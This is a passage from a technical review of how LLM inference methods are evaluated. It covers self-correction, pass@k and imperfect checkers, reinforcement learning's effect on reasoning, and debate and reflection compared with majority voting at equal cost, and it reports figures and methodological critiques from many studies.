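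Self-Refine's original first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include every concept. The feedback step then asked it to identify the missing ones, and the rewrite added them. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from making the task clear. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". With this prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, well above what Self-Refine had achieved after correction. When they applied Self-Refine's correction step to these drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%.

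Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same problem elsewhere. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first draft included worked examples with wrong labels, while its correction prompts had proper instructions. Studies testing whether a model could remove harmful content from its own writing often had not asked it to avoid such content in the first place. These experiments can still show that a second prompt repairs a bad draft, which may be useful in practice. But to show that the model can correct itself, they would have to start from the best draft it can produce with the same information.

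### Feedback that a real user could supply

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work published up to May 2024. After setting aside studies that used oracle labels or weak first prompts, they found no major study in which a model improved its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. The exception was tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

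They also found wide agreement that self-correction works when the feedback is reliable and external to the model. For a programming task, this can be an interpreter that runs the code and returns an error message. Users of the system have access to such feedback too, so they can also get the gains that depend on it. The interpreter may even serve the same purpose as the answer key did in RCI, by keeping the model from changing a correct program.

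Shinn and colleagues tested this on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt. It solved 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures, but 52% when it reflected without tests. They explain the drop by saying that the model could not tell when its program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. Both results differ from the single-attempt result by only four problems, but the explanation fits the losses on the reasoning benchmarks.

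Tests help only as far as they are accurate. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong. Reflexion scored 77.1% on the benchmark, below the 80.1% for a single attempt.

Even with genuine feedback, the comparison between first and corrected answers may be unfair. If a method uses a search engine to check a draft, the model could have used it to write the draft, so Kamoi and colleagues argue that the model should also have access to it for the first answer. A code interpreter is different because it has nothing to run until there is a draft. In their checklist for future papers, Kamoi and colleagues rule out oracle labels and require strong first prompts. They also ask researchers who report that self-correction fails to use strong correction prompts, because careless ones can make a method look worse than it is.

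### A reply based on neutral prompts

That last requirement is relevant to the results of Huang and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued that telling a model to "find problems" implies that its answer is wrong. Without using an answer key, they instead asked the model to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer, and they set the temperature to zero, whereas Huang and colleagues had used 1.

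On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.92% to 66.34% with the earlier prompts, but was 76.00% with the neutrally worded ones. Across six benchmarks, the neutral prompts raised the average scores of four models by 0.6 to 1.1 points. These results are good evidence that the wording of the critique caused much of the decline, and that self-correction need not make answers worse.

The evidence that it makes answers better is much weaker. The improvement on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92% to 76.00%, is one question out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues tried three sets of prompts on the same test questions, so they could have chosen which to favor after seeing the results, although they had a reason to expect the neutral set to do best. They reported that the average gains were statistically significant but gave no error bars. Huang and colleagues had already pointed out that searching for a better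 correction prompt relies on feedback from people or labelled examples, and that the same effort might improve the first prompt without any extra model calls. The method also uses three calls per question instead of one, for an average gain of about one point.

### Models trained to correct themselves

Since these experiments, developers have trained models to check their work as they write, so results from GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of whether current models can do this. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied why earlier models struggled by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, "The answer is 3" might follow a question asking what 1 + 1 is. A model that corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own reply has the necessary knowledge and isn't using it.

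Tsui calls this gap the blind spot and calculates it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model released in 2025. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average.

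The likely cause is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the example answers used to train models. The median answer contained none in several ordinary data sets, but 30 and 170 in two large data sets written by reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer. When several reasoning models had to continue from an error of their own, they also began with such a word most often. Further training on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

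Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, the models may not have known the right answer, in which case a prompt to look again would not help.

Tsui notes that other researchers have trained models to self-correct through reinforcement learning or by using correct answers as a training signal. This is a legitimate use of an answer key as long as the training questions are separate from the test questions. The trained model then has to determine when to stop without the answer key, as it would for a user.

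## Counting a question as solved if any attempt was right

The self-correction loops in the 2023 papers used the answer key after every attempt. Pass@k uses the key only at the end, when researchers score the answers. It counts a question as solved if any of k attempts matches the key, without requiring the system to identify which attempt was correct.

### The formula, and how well guessing does

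The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts per question and look for a correct one, but the result varies a lot between runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger pool of n attempts and calculated how often a random handful of k from the pool would include a correct one. If c of the n attempts are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

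where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls that contain only wrong attempts. Researchers calculate this for each question and average the results.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question and gets two right. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct ones. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. A shortcut that uses only the observed success rate of 20% gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives consistently low estimates.

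Researchers also choose how large a pool of samples to draw. *PythonSaga* (2024) cites the StarCoder team, who drew 200 samples per problem from open models but 20 from models available only through an API. The formula is unbiased for either pool size, but the smaller pool gives a noisier estimate.

Random guessing can produce a high pass@k score. On four-option questions, it scores 25% with one attempt, 68% with four, 90% with eight (1 − 0.75⁸) and 99% with sixteen. GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would score 76.3%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 74.2% with five attempts and a perfect checker. GPT-4o did far better than guessing on single attempts, so it presumably lost this advantage by repeating the same wrong answers. As with the self-correction loops, the score means little without the guessing score for the same number of attempts.

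### What the pool contains and what the user receives

Pass@k measures coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. The user receives only one output, and its accuracy is coverage multiplied by the selection rate, which is how often the system picks a right answer when the pool contains one. Reporting coverage alone amounts to assuming a selection rate of 100%. In the study by Hariri and colleagues, majority vote over 80 attempts had a selection rate of about 85% for the best model configuration.

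*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples increased over four orders of magnitude. Where no automatic check was available, voting and reward models (trained scorers that rank answers) improved little after several hundred samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the resulting gap using answers that other teams had released. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparison averaged over six newer reasoning models.

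| Models and questions | Attempts | Single attempt | Majority vote | Any attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, grade-school problems (Bay and Yearick) | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition problems (Bay and Yearick) | 256 | about 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Six reasoning models, AIME 2024 and 2025 (Park and colleagues) | 32 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| The same six models, easier competition problems (Park and colleagues) | 32 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

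The gap between the last two columns is widest for the smallest model and narrowest where the models already do well. Extra attempts do help, since voting produces a real gain in every row. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, voting gained 14.3 points over a single attempt, but a paper could report a gain of 22.4 points by switching to pass@32.

Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include a correct one 97% of the time, but as the number of attempts grows, the wrong answer becomes increasingly certain to win the vote. The accuracy of voting is therefore limited in the long run to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the competition problems, voting had roughly reached that limit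 after 64 attempts.

A correct answer can win with less than half the votes, because wrong answers often differ from each other. The small Llama model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the competition problems, yet voting solved 45% of them.

Drawing thousands of attempts per question also adds little precision to a benchmark score, and adding questions would help more. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 attempts per question gave about as much information about average accuracy as two independent ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

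### The August 2026 study

Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 attempts with their August 2026 study, so other researchers can test new ways of choosing an answer without generating their own attempts. They distinguish testing selection rules on the same attempts, which shows which rule chooses best, from running each complete system from the start. A complete run shows what a user would get and what it would cost, including any checking model and discarded attempts.

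They also treat pass@k as one of a set of measures, each giving the chance of at least t right answers in k attempts. Pass@k is the case t = 1, which is always the highest figure in the set. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in three attempts is 65.7%, of at least two 21.6%, and of all three 2.7%. The average of these three figures is 30%, the single-attempt accuracy.

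Across 20 configurations tested on 120 competition problems, the median score was 56.5% for one attempt and 82.1% when a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts was right. When all 80 attempts had to be right, the median was 15.0%. A company that needs the correct answer every time would care most about the last figure.

Some selection rules became less accurate as the number of attempts grew, much as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had. Hariri and colleagues tried choosing the answer the model gave the highest average probability per token. For their best configuration, this rule's accuracy fell by almost 10 points as attempts increased from one to 80, while pass@k rose by 16 points.

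On another 186 competition problems, the researchers had a model grade each attempt without seeing the correct answer, then submitted the attempt with the highest grade. They generated the attempts with Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Generating model | Any of 80 attempts right | Attempt chosen by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.6% | 86.6% |
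| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The choice of metric changes how much extra effort seems to help. Going from medium to high effort raises pass@80 by 1.6 points but raises the accuracy of the chosen answers by 5.9 points. With 186 problems, neither estimate is very precise.

The study also covers 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averaged 45.0% on single attempts and 81.9% on pass@80. But most SuperGPQA questions have about ten options, so 80 random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. The 81.9% therefore mainly reflects how often the model varied its answer. The 341 questions it got right in all 80 attempts are much better evidence of knowledge.

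### Why resampling cannot fix an imperfect checker

A program that tests each attempt could in principle turn coverage into correct answers. In *Inference Scaling FLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that this works without limit only if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Their examples come from HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of short programming problems with tests. One problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's function also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the standard tests because they contained only integers.

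Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the tests accept every correct program and a share f of the wrong ones. If the system keeps sampling until a program passes, the chance that the accepted program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If 30% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones, then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or about 81%, of the programs that pass are correct. Sampling a thousand more programs doesn't help, because the system stops at the first one that passes, and 19% of passing programs are wrong. A stronger model that writes a correct program 85% of the time would do better with one attempt and no tests. With the same tests, if a weaker model writes a correct program 10% of the time, only 53% of its passing programs are correct.

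Stroebl and colleagues tested this by accepting programs that passed the standard HumanEval tests and then judging them with HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same problems. The programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. The pattern was similar on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Choosing and scoring programs with the same tests, as is usual, would have hidden the problem, since every accepted program would have counted as correct.

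Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which makes extra attempts riskier. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an 80% success rate per attempt, and half are hard, with a 2% success rate. The tests again accept 10% of wrong programs. The system submits the first program that passes, or nothing if it reaches its attempt limit first.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Value per problem if a wrong program costs 4 and a correct one earns 1 |
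|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 5.9% | +0.17 |
| 2 | 49.1% | 10.4% | +0.07 |
| 5 | 52.7% | 20.6% | −0.30 |
| Unlimited | 57.3% | 42.7% | −1.14 |

With a perfect checker, this model would eventually reach 100% accuracy, but with the imperfect checker here it cannot exceed 57.3%. After the first few attempts, nearly all the unsolved problems are hard, and a program that passes the checker on a hard problem is usually wrong. If wrong programs are harmful, it is best in this example to stop after one attempt.

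Stroebl and colleagues did a similar calculation with 200 real samples per problem. When they counted the harm from a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. For some models, though, wrong programs became more common only slowly as attempts increased, so more sampling was worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, but in ordinary use a model would often have to write the tests, which could then reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

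### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key is also an imperfect check on whether a model can solve a mathematics problem. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers matched the key. Some of the solutions skipped essential steps. In one, the model assumed three values of a function without giving a reason.

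Lucky guesses can raise any metric based only on final answers, but they affect pass@k most because one correct attempt is enough. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, yet its pass@256 would be about 23%. A model that could rule out most of the range would guess correctly far more often.

Wang and colleagues compared pass@k on 90 AIME problems with best-of-N, in which a trained scorer chooses the answer. Pass@k was far ahead under automatic scoring, but its lead shrank considerably when they excluded solutions with faulty reasoning. Part of the original gap therefore arose because the scorer had too few sound solutions to choose from, rather than because it chose badly. They also found that faulty solutions were more common on harder benchmarks, where researchers most want to know whether extra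 sampling helps.

Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to produce long reasoning, and they used fairly small samples because they read the solutions by hand. Their standard also counts a correct but badly explained solution as a failure. That is too strict for someone who needs only the final answer, but reasonable for testing a claim that the model can do the mathematics.

### Where pass@k is the right measure

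Pass@k is a fair measure of performance when the user has a reliable checker. The clearest case is formal proof, where a model writes in a language that a computer can check line by line. A proof checker does not accept an invalid proof, so Stroebl and colleagues treat it as a true oracle. If the checker runs out of time or otherwise fails to confirm a valid proof, the system can generate another. Brown and colleagues likewise say of their own results that higher coverage leads directly to better performance where software can verify the answer. The cost of the attempts still matters, and the checker cannot detect errors in how the original problem was translated into the formal language.

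Pass@k also indicates how much a system could improve. If single-attempt accuracy is 20%, a pass@100 of 90% suggests that better selection or further training could help a lot, while a pass@100 of 22% suggests that the model itself is the limit. Researchers can use the metric this way even if no user could get the pass@k score today, as long as they don't present it as the system's accuracy.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

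The use of pass@k as a measure of potential is central to a dispute about how reasoning models improve. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts questions that a program can mark, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. This usually raises accuracy on single attempts, but researchers disagree about whether the model gains new abilities or becomes more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

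In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning across several model families, benchmarks and training algorithms. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

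Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. In a made-up example, a model initially solves question A in 30% of attempts and question B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

One objection to pass@k is that a large k rewards luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and the two metrics led to different conclusions about the effect of the training. In the individual cases they read, the original model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which weakens the claim that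 it could already solve those problems. However, the metric relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues had found that even GPT-4o was not good at spotting such flaws.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether training makes a model's attempts too similar, raising pass@1 but lowering pass@k. They compared three models trained by reinforcement learning with the model all three started from. The table shows the changes in pass@1 and pass@10, in percentage points.

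| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.5, then +1.5 | −1.0, then +1.4 | −0.9, then +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | +9.0, then +0.2 | +4.4, then +2.2 | +6.1, then −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5, then −3.6 | +0.8, then +1.2 | +6.3, then +0.2 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity, and pass@10 rose in seven of the nine comparisons. They wrote that when pass@k fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. The table doesn't support that for these models, since pass@1 rose in both cases where pass@10 fell. Both falls are small, given that one question is worth 3.3 points on each 30-question AIME and 2.5 points on the 40-question AMC set.

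The four largest gains with one attempt per question were all smaller with ten. This fits the view that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, although gains also tend to shrink when a model already solves most of the questions it can within ten attempts. The results do not rule out the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported, which concerns much larger numbers of attempts.

A fourth model, S1.1-7B, was trained on worked solutions from a stronger model instead of by reinforcement learning. Its gain on AIME 2024 grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. Training on another model's solutions may therefore add something that reinforcement learning alone does not.

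*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers used pass@k to find questions at or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, gave it a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is good evidence that the limit can move during training that includes reinforcement learning, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone moved it, because the teacher introduced the new reasoning.

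The dispute is also partly about what should count as an ability. Suppose a task has twenty steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so pass@k with a large enough k will count it as already able to do the task. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, it will complete the task 82% of the time. By the pass@k standard, the training added no new ability, but a user would see the model go from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it.

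## Debate and reflection against plain sampling at equal cost

Even when researchers score only a method's submitted answer, the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the idea behind the method. Self-Refine with three rounds of critique calls the model seven times, so comparing it with a single chain of thought gives little evidence about whether the critiques help. A fairer test compares it with a vote over seven independent answers from the same model.

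### Reading the voting curve at a method's own cost

Self-consistency works with any number of samples, so researchers can plot its accuracy against cost. Mirzaei saved compute by having the model write 16 independent solutions to each question and reusing them for every point on the curve. To estimate the accuracy of a four-sample vote, for example, a program picked four of the 16 at random, took the most common answer and added up the tokens in those four solutions. It did this 200 times for each of eight sample sizes and averaged the results.

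The number of tokens a method uses usually falls between two points on the curve, so Mirzaei interpolated linearly between them. For example, debate with the smallest model used 2,539 tokens per grade-school problem, enough for between eight and nine single answers. Debate scored 74.0%, which is 2.0 points above a single chain of thought but 5.2 points below the 79.2% that voting scored with the same number of tokens. In all four settings in which Mirzaei tested debate, it scored 2.0 to 3.4 points more than one chain of thought but 2.3 to 5.6 points less than voting with equal tokens.

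### Two earlier comparisons

Huang and colleagues ran a simpler version of this comparison in 2023, matching the number of responses instead of tokens. They reran Du and colleagues' debate with the same prompts and three copies of GPT-3.5, but on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of the original 100. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer per question.

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
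|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

Debate scores only slightly higher than a vote over three answers, the baseline in the original paper. It scores 5.2 points lower than a vote over nine answers, a gap too large to blame on the choice of the 1,319 questions. The second round of debate used three more responses and did not improve the score. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better described as another way of finding agreement between answers than as critique.

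*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to seven strategies, with a limit of 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually did best. Debate used six copies of the model and three rounds. Its first six answers were the same as six samples for a vote, so the two methods' results diverged only after each copy received the others' answers. From then on, the answers became less varied with each round, which makes the copies more likely to all settle on the same mistake.

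They also measured how well GPT-4 could judge its own answers. On GSM8K it approved 99.2% of its correct answers but caught only 15.6% of its wrong ones. This helps explain why Reflexion did far better when it used the answer key, rather than GPT-4's judgment, to determine when to retry.

Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per benchmark and reported no error bars or significance tests. Mirzaei estimated from later data that a difference between two methods on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 3 to 8 points, which is as large as many of the disputed differences.

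### Thirty-six comparisons with error bars

Mirzaei's study, dated July 2026, tested whether the 2024 conclusion holds under proper statistics. It ran Qwen2.5 open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Two of the seven methods, chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve (which asks the model to write a plan first), make a single attempt. The others were Self-Refine, debate, two versions of Reflexion, and best-of-N, in which the same model generates eight samples and chooses among them. No method had access to the correct answers. The two smaller models ran all seven methods and the 7-billion model ran four, which makes 36 comparisons across the two question sets.

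In each comparison, Mirzaei tested the method and the vote on the same 150 questions, then calculated a confidence interval with a paired bootstrap. A program drew 150 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average difference. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Because running seven tests makes a false positive more likely, Mirzaei also applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on.

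The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of voting at the same cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of methods tested in that column.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
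| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-eight, model chooses | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method was reliably better than voting, and methods were reliably worse in ten of the 36 comparisons. After Mirzaei corrected for all 36 tests, only best-of-eight with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500, remained significantly worse. The 26 comparisons without a reliable difference do not show that the methods are equal to voting, since 150 questions are too few to detect small differences.

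In five of the six columns, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain of thought but used about five to six times as many tokens. These exact ties suggest that its rewrites rarely changed the final answer. Self-Refine therefore fell behind voting, which gained accuracy from the same number of tokens.

### Choosing and counting on the same eight answers

Comparisons between whole methods can mix the effects of several differences. Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test, because a program can count votes over the same eight answers that the model chose from, so only the final selection step differs.

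| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Vote | Questions on which they disagreed | Model right when only one of them was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 | 12.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 | 9.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 | 20.0% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 | 33.3% |

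Counting answers was more accurate than letting the model choose in all six rows, and the difference was significant for the two smaller models. On GSM8K, the model's choice was about as accurate as a single random sample, so generating seven more answers added almost nothing. The smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time.

The gap nearly closes at 7 billion parameters, but the last two columns suggest that the model had not become a better judge than the vote. It disagreed with the vote less often and was still usually wrong when it did. That last point rests on very few cases, since the 33.3% in the bottom row appears to be two questions out of six. Larger models could behave differently.

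### The Reflexion run that never retried

Reflexion prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and retries only if the model answers no. The 1.5B model answered yes on all 300 questions, so it never reflected, and the method amounted to a single chain of thought plus a short check. On GSM8K it tied with debate for the highest score of the seven methods, 74.0%, using about an eighth as many tokens as debate. Someone who saw only the accuracy and token count would have concluded that reflection is very efficient.

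Mirzaei therefore added the forced version, which always runs three rounds of reflection and retrying, and it scored 71.3%. Shinn and colleagues did not publish this version, so its results are evidence about reflection in general and not about their paper. The 3B model did retry, on about a quarter of GSM8K questions and most MATH-500 questions. The wording of the check could also change these rates, so a paper on a method where the model chooses whether to run a step should report how often the step ran.

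The same run contains some unexplained noise. Chain of thought and Reflexion without retries should produce the same answers, because both were run with decoding that always takes the most probable next token, but their scores differ by three questions on GSM8K and two on MATH-500. Either the prompts or the software introduced small differences, although the paper describes these runs as exactly repeatable.

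### Weak points in the audit

Mirzaei ran voting, best-of-eight and debate once each. The bootstrap accounts for the choice of questions but not the seed, so the real uncertainty is larger than the reported intervals. This affects the comparison between best-of-eight and voting less, because both used the same answers.

A limit of 1,024 tokens per response also favoured voting. On MATH-500, many long solutions were cut off before reaching an answer and marked wrong. Voting can still produce a correct answer when a few samples are unfinished, but a single attempt has no other samples to fall back on. When Mirzaei kept only the questions on which every method had produced a readable answer, Plan-and-Solve with the 3B model (+8.5 points) and best-of-eight with the 7B model (+2.7) became significantly better than voting, and two of the significant losses stopped being significant. The remaining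 questions were easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly right. The finding that no method beats voting depends partly on how one treats unfinished answers.

Mirzaei found and disclosed two further problems with best-of-eight. The step that picks an answer puts eight full solutions into one prompt, which often exceeded the server's length limit on MATH-500. The failures unintentionally made the benchmark easier by removing questions with long solutions, which tend to be hard. For the smallest model, only 78 of 150 questions remained, and a plain chain of thought scored 67.9% on those compared with 47.3% on the full set. Mirzaei reran the failed questions.

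The second problem was a scoring error. The analysis program counted best-of-eight's stored answers as votes and ignored the answer the model chose, so best-of-eight looked as good as voting. Mirzaei noticed the error only because two figures that should have differed matched to the decimal place. After the correction, best-of-eight's score fell from the baseline level to well below it.

The paper's main interpretation depends on that correction. Before seeing the results, Mirzaei had planned to group the methods that make repeated passes over their own work: Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and debate. All 16 of their comparisons are negative. After the correction, Mirzaei replaced debate with best-of-eight to form a new group of methods in which the model assesses its own output, and all 18 of those comparisons are negative. The paper discloses this order of events. It then reports that 14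 of the remaining 20 comparisons are negative, but that count belongs to the planned grouping. The new grouping leaves 18 of the 36 comparisons, of which 12 are negative according to the table. That is also compatible with chance, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion. Some totals in the text were also not updated after the 7B model was added, such as six significant losses instead of ten.

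These errors are minor compared with the consistency of the pattern, and Mirzaei released the outputs and code so others can check them. A more serious limit is the choice of models and tasks. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and both benchmarks are mathematics, which suits voting. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a majority vote isn't possible and plain sampling may be a weaker alternative to critique.

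### Debate with more and larger models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers. The study used 100 questions from each benchmark, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
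|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three benchmarks. It was level with the vote on three benchmarks and 2.3 points behind on CommonSenseQA. Debate and the vote generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many once input is counted, because each copy of the model takes in the others' answers every round.

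In an earlier version of this comparison, debate scored an average of 1.8 points below plain sampling. Ferreira and colleagues then found that long debates were overflowing the models' context windows, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, without any error message. After they fixed this, debate scored level with plain sampling. Auditors can therefore handicap a method by accident, just as its inventors can handicap a baseline. Any audit that finds a large deficit for debate should show that the transcripts fit within the context window.

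In teams of different models, debate overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities and corrected more answers than it made wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Accuracy then stayed flat through five rounds. But a vote over the same models in the same proportions scored about one point higher than debate.

Other 2026 studies had broadly similar results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate between identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each model correct itself alone, with similar or worse accuracy. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026)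 found that one model matched or beat a team on questions that require several facts when reasoning tokens were held constant.

Tran and Kiela's explanation uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that says processing information cannot add to it. A model that reads only another model's summary therefore has no more information about the question than a model that reads everything. The argument assumes that the single model makes perfect use of what it reads. When it handles long texts badly, a team of models can perform as well.

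In a debate, other agents' messages also take up space in the context window that an agent could use for thinking. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes an agent's accuracy as a function of the tokens left for thinking. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens and then levels off, so losing thinking space to messages reduces accuracy most when the window is nearly full.

### Methods that beat voting at the same cost

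Better selection could recover some of the questions that majority voting gets wrong, though imperfect checkers limit how many. The best evidence comes from models trained to select answers, and this training seems to matter more than asking a model to judge. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model trained to verify its own answers beat voting at about 7 billion parameters. At that size, the untrained model in Mirzaei's test only matched voting.

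In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller selector. It uses five features of each candidate answer, including how common the answer is, how similar it is to the other candidates and whether the reasoning behind it stays on track. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, the selector scored higher with 18 samples than voting did with 99. With 99 samples each, its accuracy was higher than voting's by 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. These are relative increases, so 6.8% could mean a rise from 50% to 53.4%. The main results come from one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Training the selector also requires questions with known answers, which plain voting does not need.

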